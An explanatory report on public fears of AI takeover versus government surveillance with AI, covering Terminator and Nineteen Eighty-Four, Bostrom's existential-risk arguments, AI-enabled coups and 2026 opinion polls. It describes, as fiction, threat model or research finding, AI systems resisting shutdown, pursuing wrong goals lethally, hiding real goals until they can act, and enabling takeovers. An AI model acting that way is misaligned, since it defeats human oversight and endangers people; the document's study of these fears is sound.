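# Public fears of AI as a runaway machine or a surveillance state, and how governments try to win trust

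## Two fears about AI and where they come from

People who are afraid of artificial intelligence (AI) may fear quite different things. Some imagine a machine that escapes human control and turns on the people who built it, while others imagine a government that uses AI to watch its citizens and punish the ones it dislikes. A government that wants the public to accept AI needs to know which fear people have, because promising that engineers have the machine under control does little to reassure someone who is afraid of how the government will use it.

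### Skynet and Big Brother

The usual shorthand for the runaway machine is Skynet, the villain of the *Terminator* films, which began in 1984. Skynet is a computer network that a fictional company, Cyberdyne Systems, builds to run America's defences. In the second film, which gives the fullest account, bombers with Cyberdyne computers fly perfectly without crews, so Congress pays for a system that removes humans from strategic defence. Congress thus willingly gives Skynet control of the missiles, for reasons that seem sensible at the time. Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997, learns fast, and becomes self-aware on 29 August. Its operators panic and try to switch it off. Skynet responds by firing nuclear missiles at Russia, because it expects the Russian counterstrike to hit the United States. Most of humanity dies, and the survivors fight a long war against Skynet's robots.

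George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949) supplies the other picture, of a surveillance state. Its setting, Oceania, is a superstate ruled by a single Party and its leader, Big Brother, who may not exist. Telescreens, which are two-way televisions, watch people at home while broadcasting propaganda. The hero, Winston Smith, works at the Ministry of Truth, where he rewrites back issues of *The Times* to match the Party's current line and destroys the originals. He keeps a secret diary, begins a forbidden love affair and thinks he has found a resistance movement, but the man who recruits him belongs to the Thought Police. After months of torture, Winston loves Big Brother. The state watches everyone and controls the records they could use to check what it tells them. Orwell was parodying the totalitarian thinking of his day, and he believed that something like Oceania could arrive.

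Nineteen Eighty-Four contains almost no AI (the nearest thing is some machines that write novels), and the Party relies on a great many people to watch others. A policeman poses as a shopkeeper, and a small girl reports her father for what he mutters in his sleep. Readers who apply the novel to AI are adding a machine that could replace the informers, which Orwell left out. Real surveillance programmes have since been named Skynet too, so a speaker who uses the word could mean either fear.

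### How the two fears differ

Takeover fear is the fear that AI systems will act on their own against humanity, as Skynet does. Surveillance fear is the fear that a government will use AI to watch, judge and control its citizens. This kind of rule, which relies on digital technology to monitor people, shape what they know and suppress opposition, is called techno-authoritarianism.

| | Takeover fear | Surveillance fear |
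|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The AI system, against its makers' wishes | Officials, with AI as their instrument |
| Who suffers | Everyone, including the people who built the system | Citizens, dissenters and minorities above all; the rulers gain |
| When | In the future, perhaps soon | Now, with worse to come |
| What would count as evidence | Tests in which AI systems deceive people or resist control | Contracts, laws, leaked files, arrests |
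| What remedy it suggests | Limits on AI developers | Limits on the state |

The argument that researchers make requires neither consciousness nor hatred, so the films mislead when they show Skynet waking up and defending itself. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) describes a superintelligence, a machine far cleverer than any human, whose makers give it the wrong goal when they ask it to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device and kills the person who asked.

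The term "surveillance state" is a little too narrow. One of the cases in *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) is Flock Safety, a private company whose cameras read car licence plates. The study argues that design and deployment choices can enable authoritarian practices in democracies as well as dictatorships. It also urges policymakers to treat the danger as current, because it doesn't depend on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most mental work.

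AI takeover is still a forecast, but some of the people closest to the technology do not think it is far off. Dario Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models already pose real risks to computer security, that they could soon increase the danger of biological attack, and that serious trouble from AI acting on its own "may not be far behind". Amodei runs Anthropic, which builds such models, so he has inside knowledge and also a commercial interest in how governments respond.

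The difference in evidence matters most when judging whether the fears are right. A journalist can read a police force's camera contract or interview a man whom the police stopped because of it, but nobody can study a past AI takeover. Bostrom pointed out that people learned to manage dangers such as car accidents and epidemics by trial and error, and that they have no comparable experience with threats to the whole species. Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as laboratory demonstrations of AI systems that hide their real goals until they can act on them. Bostrom later argued in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that ignorance is itself a reason for care, just as a cave is unsafe to enter if you cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives there. That seems right, but it leaves open how likely the danger is, which is what experts mostly disagree about. Surveillance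 fear has a similar gap, since there is plenty of evidence of governments watching people with AI but none of an AI dictatorship that can never fall.

In his essay, Amodei proposes remedies for each fear. To guard against dangerous models, he wants outside experts to test the most powerful ones for four risks (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three). He also wants the government to be able to block any model that fails. To guard against an overbearing state, he wants to ban fully autonomous weapons at home and close the legal gap that lets American agencies buy personal data in bulk from private companies. He would also give anyone facing government action access to AI at least as capable as the government's own.

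### Where the fears meet

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Bostrom introduced the term in 2002, and his definition includes dictatorship because it could cause such a loss. His list of disasters has "flawed superintelligence" and, next, a repressive totalitarian regime that rules the world. He thought a superintelligent machine could lead to either. It would take over if its makers got its goals wrong, but a small group that controlled it could also use it to take power by giving it goals that served them. The Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* page, a reference entry on a site for AI safety researchers, also lists permanent global totalitarianism alongside extinction.

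This fear depends on totalitarian rule being permanent. Bostrom classed a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years as horrible but endurable, since humanity could recover from it. History gives some grounds for expecting recovery. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2005), remarked that the best thing one can say about the main totalitarian regimes is that they did not last very long. According to *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, such regimes have always fallen to outside forces, resistance at home, or a slow drift in their own values.

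Some argue that AI changes this because surveillance can find the resistance before it organises, and autonomous weapons can put an army in the hands of one person, with no soldiers to refuse an order. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei stresses that autocrats today need people to carry out their orders, and that people have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be. He also writes that American law would probably allow the government to record conversations on street corners, but that until now nobody could have sorted through so many recordings. AI could transcribe them all and work out who is loyal and who is not.

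*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests a way to keep values from drifting that no human regime has had. A government could save a copy of a perfectly loyal AI model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies, so that loyalty never fades from one generation to the next. The argument is weakest on outside enemies, because it assumes a world government or at least a world without serious rivals. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats the danger as serious but says it seems less likely than some other global catastrophes.

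Automated repression might also endanger the people who order it. Dictators control their subordinates by threatening them. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that autonomous AI agents can't be frightened into confessing or obeying, and that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. This contradicts the picture of the endlessly loyal copy. The two accounts differ on whether engineers can make powerful AI systems reliably do what their owners want. If they can, the danger is the dictator, but if they can't, a state that has handed its police and army to machines is in the position of the generals in *Terminator*, who lost control of theirs.

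Some researchers treat the two problems together because of that shared mechanism. *AI-enabled coups*, which introduces a report on how a small group could use AI to seize a country, finds that the threat closely resembles an AI takeover, but with a person in charge. Many of the same precautions guard against both, including audits for hidden loyalties in a model, openness about what models can do, monitoring of what they do, and security against insiders who might tamper with training.

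### Where the fears conflict

The state usually has to enforce limits on AI developers. Bostrom's 2013 paper compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Sooner or later humanity may draw a black one, a technology that is easy to make and terribly destructive, with no effective defence. He names surveillance among the measures that could prevent this. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on Bostrom's later work on the same idea, argues that because people often defend liberty on the ground that it speeds up technical progress, the defence becomes an argument against liberty if progress may end in catastrophe. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that an overreaction to individuals who misuse AI could open the way to a totalitarian regime that AI then keeps in power.

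The severity of the conflict depends on whom the state has to control. Only a few companies can build the most powerful models, and inspectors can test those models without reading anyone's private messages. Amodei's proposal takes this approach, confining the blocking power to his four risks and adding protections against political favouritism. But if dangerous systems became cheap enough to build at home, controlling them would mean watching a great many people, and governments could then ease the fear of takeover only by making the fear of surveillance more justified. Even the narrow version requires citizens to trust officials to stay within the four risks, and people with a strong fear of surveillance doubt that they will.

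One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* supposed that a human dictator would destroy a tenth of the value of humanity's future, and an AI takeover nearly all of it. If the dictator's victory also ruled out an AI takeover, the commenter argued, anyone who put the chance of a takeover above 10 per cent should prefer the dictator. Another commenter replied that the dictator's victory might not rule one out. A person who seizes a country with AI cannot use other people to keep the AI in check, since most of them oppose the plan, so the coup would give a disloyal system its easiest chance to take over. The reply seems stronger, at least for a coup that relies on AI from the start.

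### Framing, survey experiments and trust

Governments that want to calm either fear have to decide how to frame AI. To frame a subject is to emphasize some aspects of it over others. Amodei, for example, complains that people in his industry frame public worry about AI as a marketing problem, while he frames it as democratic accountability at work.

Researchers often test whether a frame changes minds by running a survey experiment, in which different groups read different texts and then answer the same question. Because the groups are chosen at random, any difference in their answers must come from the texts or from chance. For example, half the respondents might read that their city uses AI to shorten hospital queues, and the other half that it uses AI to scan faces in the street. Both groups then say how much they trust the city.

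Such a study measures trust, which the philosopher Onora O'Neill has long distinguished from trustworthiness. People give trust to an institution, which is trustworthy if it deserves that trust. O'Neill's lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* gives an example of each kind of mismatch. Investors trusted Bernard Madoff with billions and lost them to his fraud, while some parents mistrusted the MMR vaccine and exposed their children to measles. In her view, trust is worth having only where it is well placed, so a campaign that raised trust in an undeserving government would leave citizens worse off.

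She also doubts how much polls reveal. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, one of her Reith Lectures for the BBC, O'Neill (2002) observed that people tell pollsters they mistrust many institutions but continue to rely on them, even when they have alternatives. Someone who really mistrusted tap water, for example, could boil it or buy bottled water. Where people have no alternative, though, their behaviour is poor evidence of either trust or mistrust. This is the case for much of what governments do with AI. People can't choose a different police force or tax office, so researchers who want to know whether people trust these bodies' use of AI have to rely heavily on what people say.

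## What surveys find about each fear

Pollsters often ask whether people are worried about AI, but they seldom ask whether people fear the machine itself or its owners. In September 2026, pollsters at Quinnipiac University in the United States came close to asking this.

### Machines or people

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38 per cent very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat). When asked which worried them more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent chose harm by autonomous AI agents, which are systems that act on their own. Most of the rest had no opinion.

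At least 40 per cent of adults were concerned about human survival but did not choose the agents, even if everyone who chose the agents was also concerned about survival. Some of these adults presumably fear both but think people are the greater menace. Others may have been thinking of people, such as a terrorist who uses AI to design a virus. The 73 per cent figure therefore includes fear of an AI takeover but does not measure that fear alone.

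The 52 per cent is an even poorer measure of surveillance fear. "Humans" covers criminals and companies as well as states, and many respondents probably had companies in mind, since 74 per cent of them had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The question was also about harm to humanity, which fits a biological weapon better than a police camera. Someone who mainly worries that officials will read her messages might not recognise that worry in either option.

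Another pollster, YouGov, did ask about the government by name. In its survey of 2,177 American citizens between 18 February and 1 March 2026, 76 per cent were concerned about technology's effects on government surveillance and 83 per cent about its effects on personal privacy. Only 41 per cent were concerned that a technology would cause the end of the human race, while 45 per cent were not. People who had worked in the technology industry gave similar answers (71 per cent for surveillance and 43 per cent for the end of humanity). Because the same people answered both questions, the gap between concern about surveillance and concern about extinction can't come from different samples.

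The YouGov survey shows that unease about government surveillance is more common than unease about extinction, but not that it is stronger. The two questions differ in severity. Mild unease is enough for someone to be concerned about technology's effects on surveillance, but to be concerned that technology will kill everyone, they have to take a very dark possibility seriously. A permanent dictatorship would be a fairer comparison with extinction. YouGov also asked about "technology", which includes phones and ordinary cameras, so it is unclear how much of the 76 per cent concerns AI.

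### How the method changes the answer

YouGov's 41 per cent and Quinnipiac's 73 per cent seven months later can't show whether fear of extinction rose, because the pollsters asked different questions and find their respondents in different ways. YouGov asked whether a technology *will* cause the end of the human race. Quinnipiac asked whether AI *could potentially* threaten human survival, which is much easier to agree with. Fear may well have risen, though, since Quinnipiac's poll followed public warnings about rogue AI agents.

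For a probability sample, pollsters draw people at random from the whole population, for example by dialling random telephone numbers. YouGov instead selects people from an opt-in panel, which anyone can join, and weights the answers so that the sample matches the country on traits such as age, education and past votes. Weighting corrects the imbalances a pollster knows about, but people who sign up to answer surveys online may differ from other people in ways nobody has measured.

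Opt-in polls can give very different results from surveys of randomly recruited panels. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, an article on Our World in Data, describes an opt-in poll in which 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When the Pew Research Center put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, 3 per cent agreed. Such errors most distort estimates of rare opinions, because a few careless or joking answers can multiply the apparent number of people who hold them. This is a good reason to be cautious about YouGov's finding that 14 per cent of respondents were "very" concerned about the end of humanity, but a weaker reason to doubt that surveillance worries more people, since careless answers would tend to narrow the gap between the two fears.

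Roser compared five surveys of American adults that all used probability samples, and left out opt-in polls. Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos carried them out between March and October 2026, with samples of 1,320 to 3,488 people. Each pollster asked a different general question about AI, and each found more negative views than positive ones.

The surveys differed widely, however, on how many people like AI. Pew let people answer that they were equally concerned and excited, and 37 per cent did. Another 52 per cent were more concerned than excited, and only 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. Gallup also offered a middle answer and also found 9 per cent positive. Quinnipiac, in an earlier poll in March, asked only whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's daily lives. In that poll, 55 per cent said more harm, close to Pew's negative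 share, but 34 per cent said more good.

The Pew and Quinnipiac results probably differ partly because most people who choose the middle answer would lean towards AI if a pollster pushed them. But Pew asks about feelings and Quinnipiac about consequences, and a person can expect AI to do more good than harm and still feel uneasy about it. Citing the 34 per cent as evidence of enthusiasm would be an overstatement. In the Ipsos survey, only 2 per cent called AI "extremely good" for society, while 17 per cent called it "extremely bad".

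General questions like these also don't reveal what people are worried about. Someone who is "more concerned than excited" may be thinking about a runaway AI, losing their job or a child's homework. Pew's latest survey shows that people's worries can be far from both fears. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports that Pew surveyed 5,273 adults between 12 and 18 October and found that more now think AI is moving too fast. The share who expect AI to harm the environment and schools over the next 20 years rose sharply, and young adults drove that rise.

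In April 2026 YouGov had an AI interviewer ask people what they would say to the leaders of the biggest AI companies, and then follow up on their answers. Of the 1,184 Americans interviewed, 20 per cent raised existential risk and 21 per cent raised privacy, data and surveillance. Of the 1,263 Britons, 26 per cent raised catastrophic risk and 18 per cent raised privacy and surveillance. Jobs came up more often than either fear in both countries, raised by 29 per cent of Americans and 31 per cent of Britons. The Americans who raised existential risk came back to it nearly six times each, in conversations of at most 12 questions.

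The two fears are about equally common in these interviews, whereas surveillance had a large lead in the March survey. But YouGov warns that the interviewees, who volunteered to chat with an AI, do not represent either country. The categories are also broad. Existential risk includes people turning AI into a weapon, and privacy includes complaints about companies that train their models on personal data. The interviews probably understate fear of the state, because the interviewer invited people to address company bosses, which gave them little reason to bring up the police or the security services.

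### Concern and priority

People can also be concerned about something without expecting it to happen or caring about it very much. The online magazine The Argument looked at this in a poll of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 27 per cent of voters thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their top two issues. The fear looks large or small depending on which measure one picks:

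| What Americans said in 2026 | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI systems could threaten human survival, and this concerns me | 73% | Quinnipiac, September |
| Autonomous AI agents worry me more than people who use AI to do harm | 33% | Quinnipiac, September |
| AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% | The Argument, May–June |
| Existential risk, raised without prompting | 20% | YouGov interviews, April |
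| AI is one of my top two issues | 6% | The Argument, May–June |

Different pollsters surveyed different groups in different months, so the exact gaps between their results mean little. The overall pattern still makes sense. A person who thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of extinction has good reason to be concerned but would not call it likely, just as people insure their houses against fires they don't expect.

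The magazine's headline goes too far in concluding that these voters "don't care", because they could choose only two issues and other things were pressing. Shortly before the November midterm elections, Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reported from Gallup's polling that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were voters' top priorities. Another pre-election survey, described in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), also put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI. Voters can rank food prices above an AI catastrophe because they have to deal with food prices this week.

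### How countries differ

Americans are unusually concerned about AI. When Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries in 2025, 34 per cent of people in the median country were more concerned than excited about AI, 42 per cent were equally concerned and excited, and 16 per cent were more excited. In the United States, 52 per cent were more concerned, but that figure is from a year later, so part of the difference may be due to timing.

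Americans also have little faith in their government to handle AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of AI statistics, draws on a survey that Ipsos ran in 30 countries in the spring of 2025. Only 31 per cent of Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country and well below the average of 54 per cent. Japan (32 per cent), Great Britain (39) and France (42) were also well below average, while India (65), Indonesia (76) and Singapore (81) were above it.

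The wording of the question affects these results too. When Pew asked Americans in the same season whether they trusted their government to regulate AI *effectively*, 44 per cent did and 47 per cent did not. That is 13 points more trust than Ipsos found, a bigger difference than the gap between the United States and France in the Ipsos survey. The gap between the United States and Singapore is too big for wording to explain, but the order of countries near the bottom of the list is not very reliable.

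The British research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security (GZERO Media, 2026). By contrast, 6 per cent of American voters told The Argument that AI was a top issue. They were asked about today's issues, so they had to weigh AI against immediate concerns such as this month's bills, whereas people asked about the next five years could name a danger that has not arrived yet.

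People in the poll's richer countries were generally more pessimistic about AI than those in its poorer ones. Americans and Canadians were the most likely to think AI would make society worse on balance, followed by the French, British and Germans. Nigerians were the most hopeful, followed by Vietnamese, Indians and Brazilians. Loss of human control over advanced AI was among the most common fears, along with job losses and misuse by bad actors, and many people described AI "taking control" as a major source of anxiety. Fear of an AI takeover is therefore not limited to Americans. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026), a Politico report on the same poll, adds that Americans worried most about misinformation, deepfakes (convincing fake images, audio or video of real people) and job losses.

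*AI and the Future of Work* (King's College London, 2026) reports an Opinium survey of 2,000 people in Britain, carried out in April 2026. It found that 41 per cent said they were afraid of AI, 48 per cent would rather avoid it, and only 24 per cent thought it was positive for humanity, but 43 per cent expected to use it. University students were much more hopeful than the general public, with 43 per cent calling AI positive for humanity.

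The researchers did not ask the 41 per cent who said they were afraid what they were afraid of. The rest of the survey concentrates on work. It found that 69 per cent were worried about the economic impact of job losses and that 22 per cent expected AI to destroy jobs fast enough to cause civil unrest. The survey provides almost no evidence about whether the British fear the Home Office's use of AI.

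### Which questions reveal fear of the state

People may distrust the government's ability to regulate AI because they think it will do too little, so low trust is not clear evidence that they fear surveillance. In the United States, too little regulation seems to be a more common concern than too much. In a 2025 survey included in the Stanford HAI report, 41 per cent of Americans thought federal regulation of AI would not go far enough, 27 per cent thought it would go too far, and most of the rest were unsure. According to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026), a Reuters/Ipsos poll in October 2026 found that most voters thought the president's administration and Congress were taking the risks too lightly, and wanted new rules.

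The British feel much the same. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reports that two-thirds of respondents to the King's College survey want the government to regulate AI companies closely even if that slows development. They want the state to do more, which is close to the opposite of fearing it. Someone can want strict limits on both companies and the police, but a question about regulating companies measures only the first.

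High trust is just as hard to interpret. In a survey, 81 per cent of Singaporeans said they trust their government to regulate AI, but the question was not about whether they mind being watched. In countries where criticising the government can be risky, some people may also give pollsters the safe answer, so fear of surveillance may be hardest to measure where it is most justified.

Questions about the state's own use of technology are more revealing. YouGov asked Americans whom they trusted to use technology responsibly, and the answers depended heavily on party. Half of Republicans trusted the US government, but only 29 per cent of Democrats did. For law enforcement agencies the figures were 71 and 45 per cent, and for the military 77 and 47 per cent. A Republican was president at the time, so part of the gap may reflect who was in charge rather than settled views of what governments should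 be allowed to do. A single survey can't show whether the parties would switch places under a Democratic president. Only 22 per cent of Americans trusted politicians.

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes from 2011 to 2025. It found that people are more supportive of AI where it seems to help a human do a job, as in medical diagnosis, and more sceptical where it threatens civil liberties, as in surveillance. Attitudes also depend on trust in the institution that uses the system. The same person might therefore support AI in a hospital and object to it in a police station, and a pollster who asked only about "AI" in general would miss both opinions.

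The review also shows that researchers have studied the two fears unevenly. It includes 29 studies of AI in security, but artificial general intelligence was almost absent from the empirical work, which the reviewers found a little surprising. Until recently, academics had a fair amount of evidence about how people feel when the state uses AI, but very little about whether they expect AI to escape control. Commercial pollsters have since asked about extinction many times, but they seldom ask about state surveillance with AI in the same survey and in equally strong wording. A survey that did so would settle much of what the 2026 polls leave open.

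### Does takeover fear drive hostility to AI?

Some observers think technology leaders talk about Skynet far more than the public does. Caroline Orr Bueno, a behavioural scientist quoted in Newswav (2026), argued that "fears of skynet are not what is primarily driving anti-AI sentiment". She agreed that such fears exist but thought most people were far more concerned about their pay and the cost of utilities.

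The fight over data centres, the large buildings full of computers that AI runs on, offers good evidence for her view. In Gallup's polling, seven in ten Americans opposed having one in their area, including 48 per cent who were strongly opposed (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). Quinnipiac asked a similar question in March and found 65 per cent against. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) reports that 72 per cent cited electricity costs and 64 per cent cited water use. In the same March survey, 70 per cent expected advances in AI to reduce the number of jobs (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026).

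Data centres are a slightly unfair test, though, because they raise local bills and use local water, so neighbours mention those costs. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone has no more reason to object to a data centre nearby than to one in another state.

The Argument's figures allow a better test. They show that 27 per cent of voters think extinction is likely, and 25 per cent think so but leave AI out of their top two issues. That leaves about 2 per cent who think extinction is likely and also put AI in their top two. They make up roughly a third of the 6 per cent who rank AI that highly, while about 27 per cent of all other voters think extinction is likely. The voters who care most about AI are therefore hardly more likely than other voters to expect it to wipe out humanity, which suggests that most of them care about it for other reasons. This is weak evidence because the calculation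 depends on about 60 people and on rounded figures, but it is consistent with Orr Bueno.

Many people do take the danger seriously, however, and want AI development restricted. Over half of American voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI, according to a poll described in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026). In Quinnipiac's September poll, 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and another 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. In the same poll, 86 per cent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Electricity bills are unlikely to explain all of this, although people who worry about jobs or deepfakes also have reason to want a slower pace.

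Orr Bueno is probably right about what makes people angry enough to turn up at a planning meeting or change their vote. But a government would be wrong to infer that it can ignore takeover fear, because a fear most people hold only weakly can still limit what they will accept. The fear could also quickly become more urgent. Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, compares it to the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights across the United States. Polls had long shown that overturning *Roe* would be unpopular, but they did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it in 2022.

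## How films and novels shape what people imagine

Many voters who think AI could wipe out humanity still rank other issues above it, possibly because they know the danger mostly from films and are used to putting a film's events out of mind once it ends. Fiction may have created their fear, or it may only have given them a way to describe it. This matters to governments because happier stories could weaken a fear that fiction created, but would do little about one that people have for other reasons.

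### Three routes from fiction to opinion

Cultivation is a slow change in people's beliefs that comes from seeing the same kind of story many times. Researchers first proposed it for television as a whole and later for single genres. If it explains attitudes to AI, people who watch a lot of science fiction should see AI differently from people who watch little. How their views should differ is less obvious, because the genre includes both HAL 9000, the murderous ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and Data, the loyal android officer in *Star Trek*.

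Narrative transportation is absorption in a story, which lowers people's resistance to it. A viewer desperate for the heroine to escape a robot does not stop to ask how the robot got its goals. Jones and Paris (2018) point out in *It's the End of the World and They Know It* that people are less inclined to argue with stories, and give this as one reason to study how fiction affects politics. Absorbing stories do not have to be frightening, though. Appel, Krause and colleagues argue in *Meaning Through Fiction* that science fiction gives meaning to new technologies that people would otherwise find disconcerting.

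Fiction can also give people images to think and talk with, whether or not they believe them. *Popular culture and genetics; friend, foe or something more complex?* describes studies about genetics in which people borrowed from films and novels while knowing that these were fiction. Drezner, in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, explains that the habit is so strong with AI because history has very few examples of a technology that nearly ended the world, so experts and ordinary citizens both turn to fictional ones.

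These routes should have different effects. If fiction works through cultivation, heavy viewers should hold different beliefs from light viewers. If it works through transportation, the viewers most absorbed in a film should come away closest to its view of the world. But if fiction mainly supplies images, people who have never seen *Terminator* should still be able to refer to it, and their doing so should be weak evidence of what they expect to happen.

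### What Hungarian students could imagine

Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, interviewed 60 students in Budapest aged 19 to 23. They excluded anyone studying science, technology, engineering or mathematics, or working in IT, because they wanted people without expert knowledge. They held half the interviews between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and half between October 2024 and February 2025. They asked each student to imagine a bad future and a good one involving robots and AI, regardless of how likely either was, and separately asked what the student actually expected.

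The students easily imagined bad futures. For many, the first image came from *Terminator*, while others named *The Matrix* or the television series *Black Mirror*. One student described a world in flames and a civil war between humans and robots, then added that this probably came from a film whose title he didn't know. Another, when asked about a distant negative future, said only "Like the Matrix!" About a third of the students sometimes answered this way, naming a film and trusting the interviewer to fill in the rest.

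The students' descriptions of good futures were mostly short and vague. One student hoped that healthcare and education would be much better and every country safer. Others wanted robots to do the washing-up, or a house that would obey spoken commands. Life in these futures was easier but otherwise much like life now. More than half of the students said the bad future was easier to talk about, and a smaller group said the good one was. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap". They think it arose because the students could borrow from plenty of films when describing a disaster but hardly any when describing a success.

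Students could describe a war against robots in detail without expecting one. They generally thought the worst outcomes unlikely and placed them 100 to 200 years away. Only two considered science fiction highly realistic and six considered it entirely unrealistic, while most of the others thought it exaggerated something true. A few disliked the gloom of the films so much that they became more positive about AI.

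The interviews fit the idea of a stock of images. Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction without prompting, but only 15 said they liked it, so at least 35 drew on the genre without saying they liked it. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Another had picked up the idea of an AI takeover from other people and internet jokes.

Vicsek and Pinter also point out that seven of the eight students who denied that science fiction had influenced them still mentioned it. This is weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because people can use fiction to describe opinions they formed in other ways, for example by calling a law Orwellian.

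The later group relied less on films. Many of these students had used ChatGPT or similar tools, and they talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions. Some felt that using AI had shown them how exaggerated the films were, but others wondered what might come next if a chatbot could already hold a fluent conversation.

Sixty students in one city can't represent Hungary or the wider world. Vicsek and Pinter note that young, educated people may be less afraid of AI than their elders and have probably seen more dystopian fiction. The Hungarian setting may matter less, because Hungarians largely watch the same Hollywood films as people elsewhere. The wording of the questions is a bigger problem, because asking for a very negative future many decades away is likely to produce answers that resemble disaster films. The interviews also didn't compare AI with another technology,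 so it is possible that people find disasters easier to describe whatever the subject, just as many readers find Dante's hell more vivid than his paradise.

For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars in the summer of 2020. The scholars complained that the usual stories present AI either as a threat or as a cure for everything, and they wanted more realistic stories about everyday uses. Vicsek and Pinter would prefer more ambitious stories, with detailed pictures of a better society that people could argue about. Neither set of interviews tested whether such stories would change anyone's mind.

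### What surveys say about belief

Larger surveys give little support to cultivation theory. For *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative panel of 1,936 American adults in March 2020, and 1,205 of them again that autumn. They measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4, using questions about developing, funding and banning it. Overall, how often people watched science fiction predicted neither their support in March nor any change in it by autumn.

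Viewing did matter in combination with other habits. The table gives the support for AI that their statistical model predicted for the autumn:

| | Seldom watches science fiction | Often watches science fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Seldom follows technology news | 2.33 | 2.40 |
| Often follows technology news | 2.30 | 2.89 |
| Seldom talks about technology | 2.59 | 2.65 |
| Often talks about technology | 2.48 | 1.77 |

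Science fiction fans who followed technology news became keener on AI, while fans who often talked about technology with friends, family or colleagues turned against it. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the mostly favourable news of the time made friendly robots seem believable and menacing ones far-fetched. Conversation may have had the opposite effect because killer robots are more fun to talk about. Both explanations are guesses made after seeing the results. The combined effects were also small, and adding them to the model explained less than one extra percentage point of the differences between people.

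The researchers also asked for the first thing that came to mind about AI. Nearly half of the answers were general ones such as robots or computers. About 11 per cent mentioned science fiction, and only 35 people, under 2 per cent, mentioned Terminator or Skynet. Vicsek and Pinter's students in the Budapest interviews did name *Terminator*, but only after being asked to imagine a bad future. People may think of the film when they have to imagine a disaster, but not usually when they think about AI.

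Frequent viewers in the American survey were more likely to mention science fiction but no more likely to describe AI as dangerous or out of control. People who mentioned science fiction were also no less supportive of AI than those who didn't. Both results are hard to explain by cultivation, but they make sense if fiction supplies people with images of AI.

The evidence on armed robots is more mixed. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter published a survey experiment in 2018 and summarised it on the website Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, sometimes calling them "killer robots". They also asked which science fiction films and series people had seen, asking half the sample before the questions about weapons and the other half afterwards. Neither the frightening name nor the reminder of films had a significant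 effect overall. Carpenter had also found in an earlier survey that the name made no difference.

People who had seen a lot of science fiction, however, were more opposed to the weapons. Answering the film questions first increased their opposition further, though Young and Carpenter found this effect only among the most devoted fans. Because the researchers controlled who got this reminder, the result is fairly good evidence that thinking about films can sharpen a fan's opinion. They did not control who had watched the films, so the link between viewing and opposition could have other causes. The reminder was also only a list of titles, which is a much weaker exposure to fiction than watching *Terminator*.

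Believing that films depict AI realistically may matter more than watching them. For *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022), Nader, Toprac and colleagues ran focus groups at the University of Texas at Austin and then, in spring 2020, an online survey of 1,222 Americans, with quotas for age, education and gender. People who said they got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to think that AI can take over the world. Among those who thought entertainment depicts AI realistically, 24 per cent believed this, compared with 19 per cent of those who thought the depictions unrealistic. The researchers report this link as statistically significant, but a gap of that size could easily be chance.

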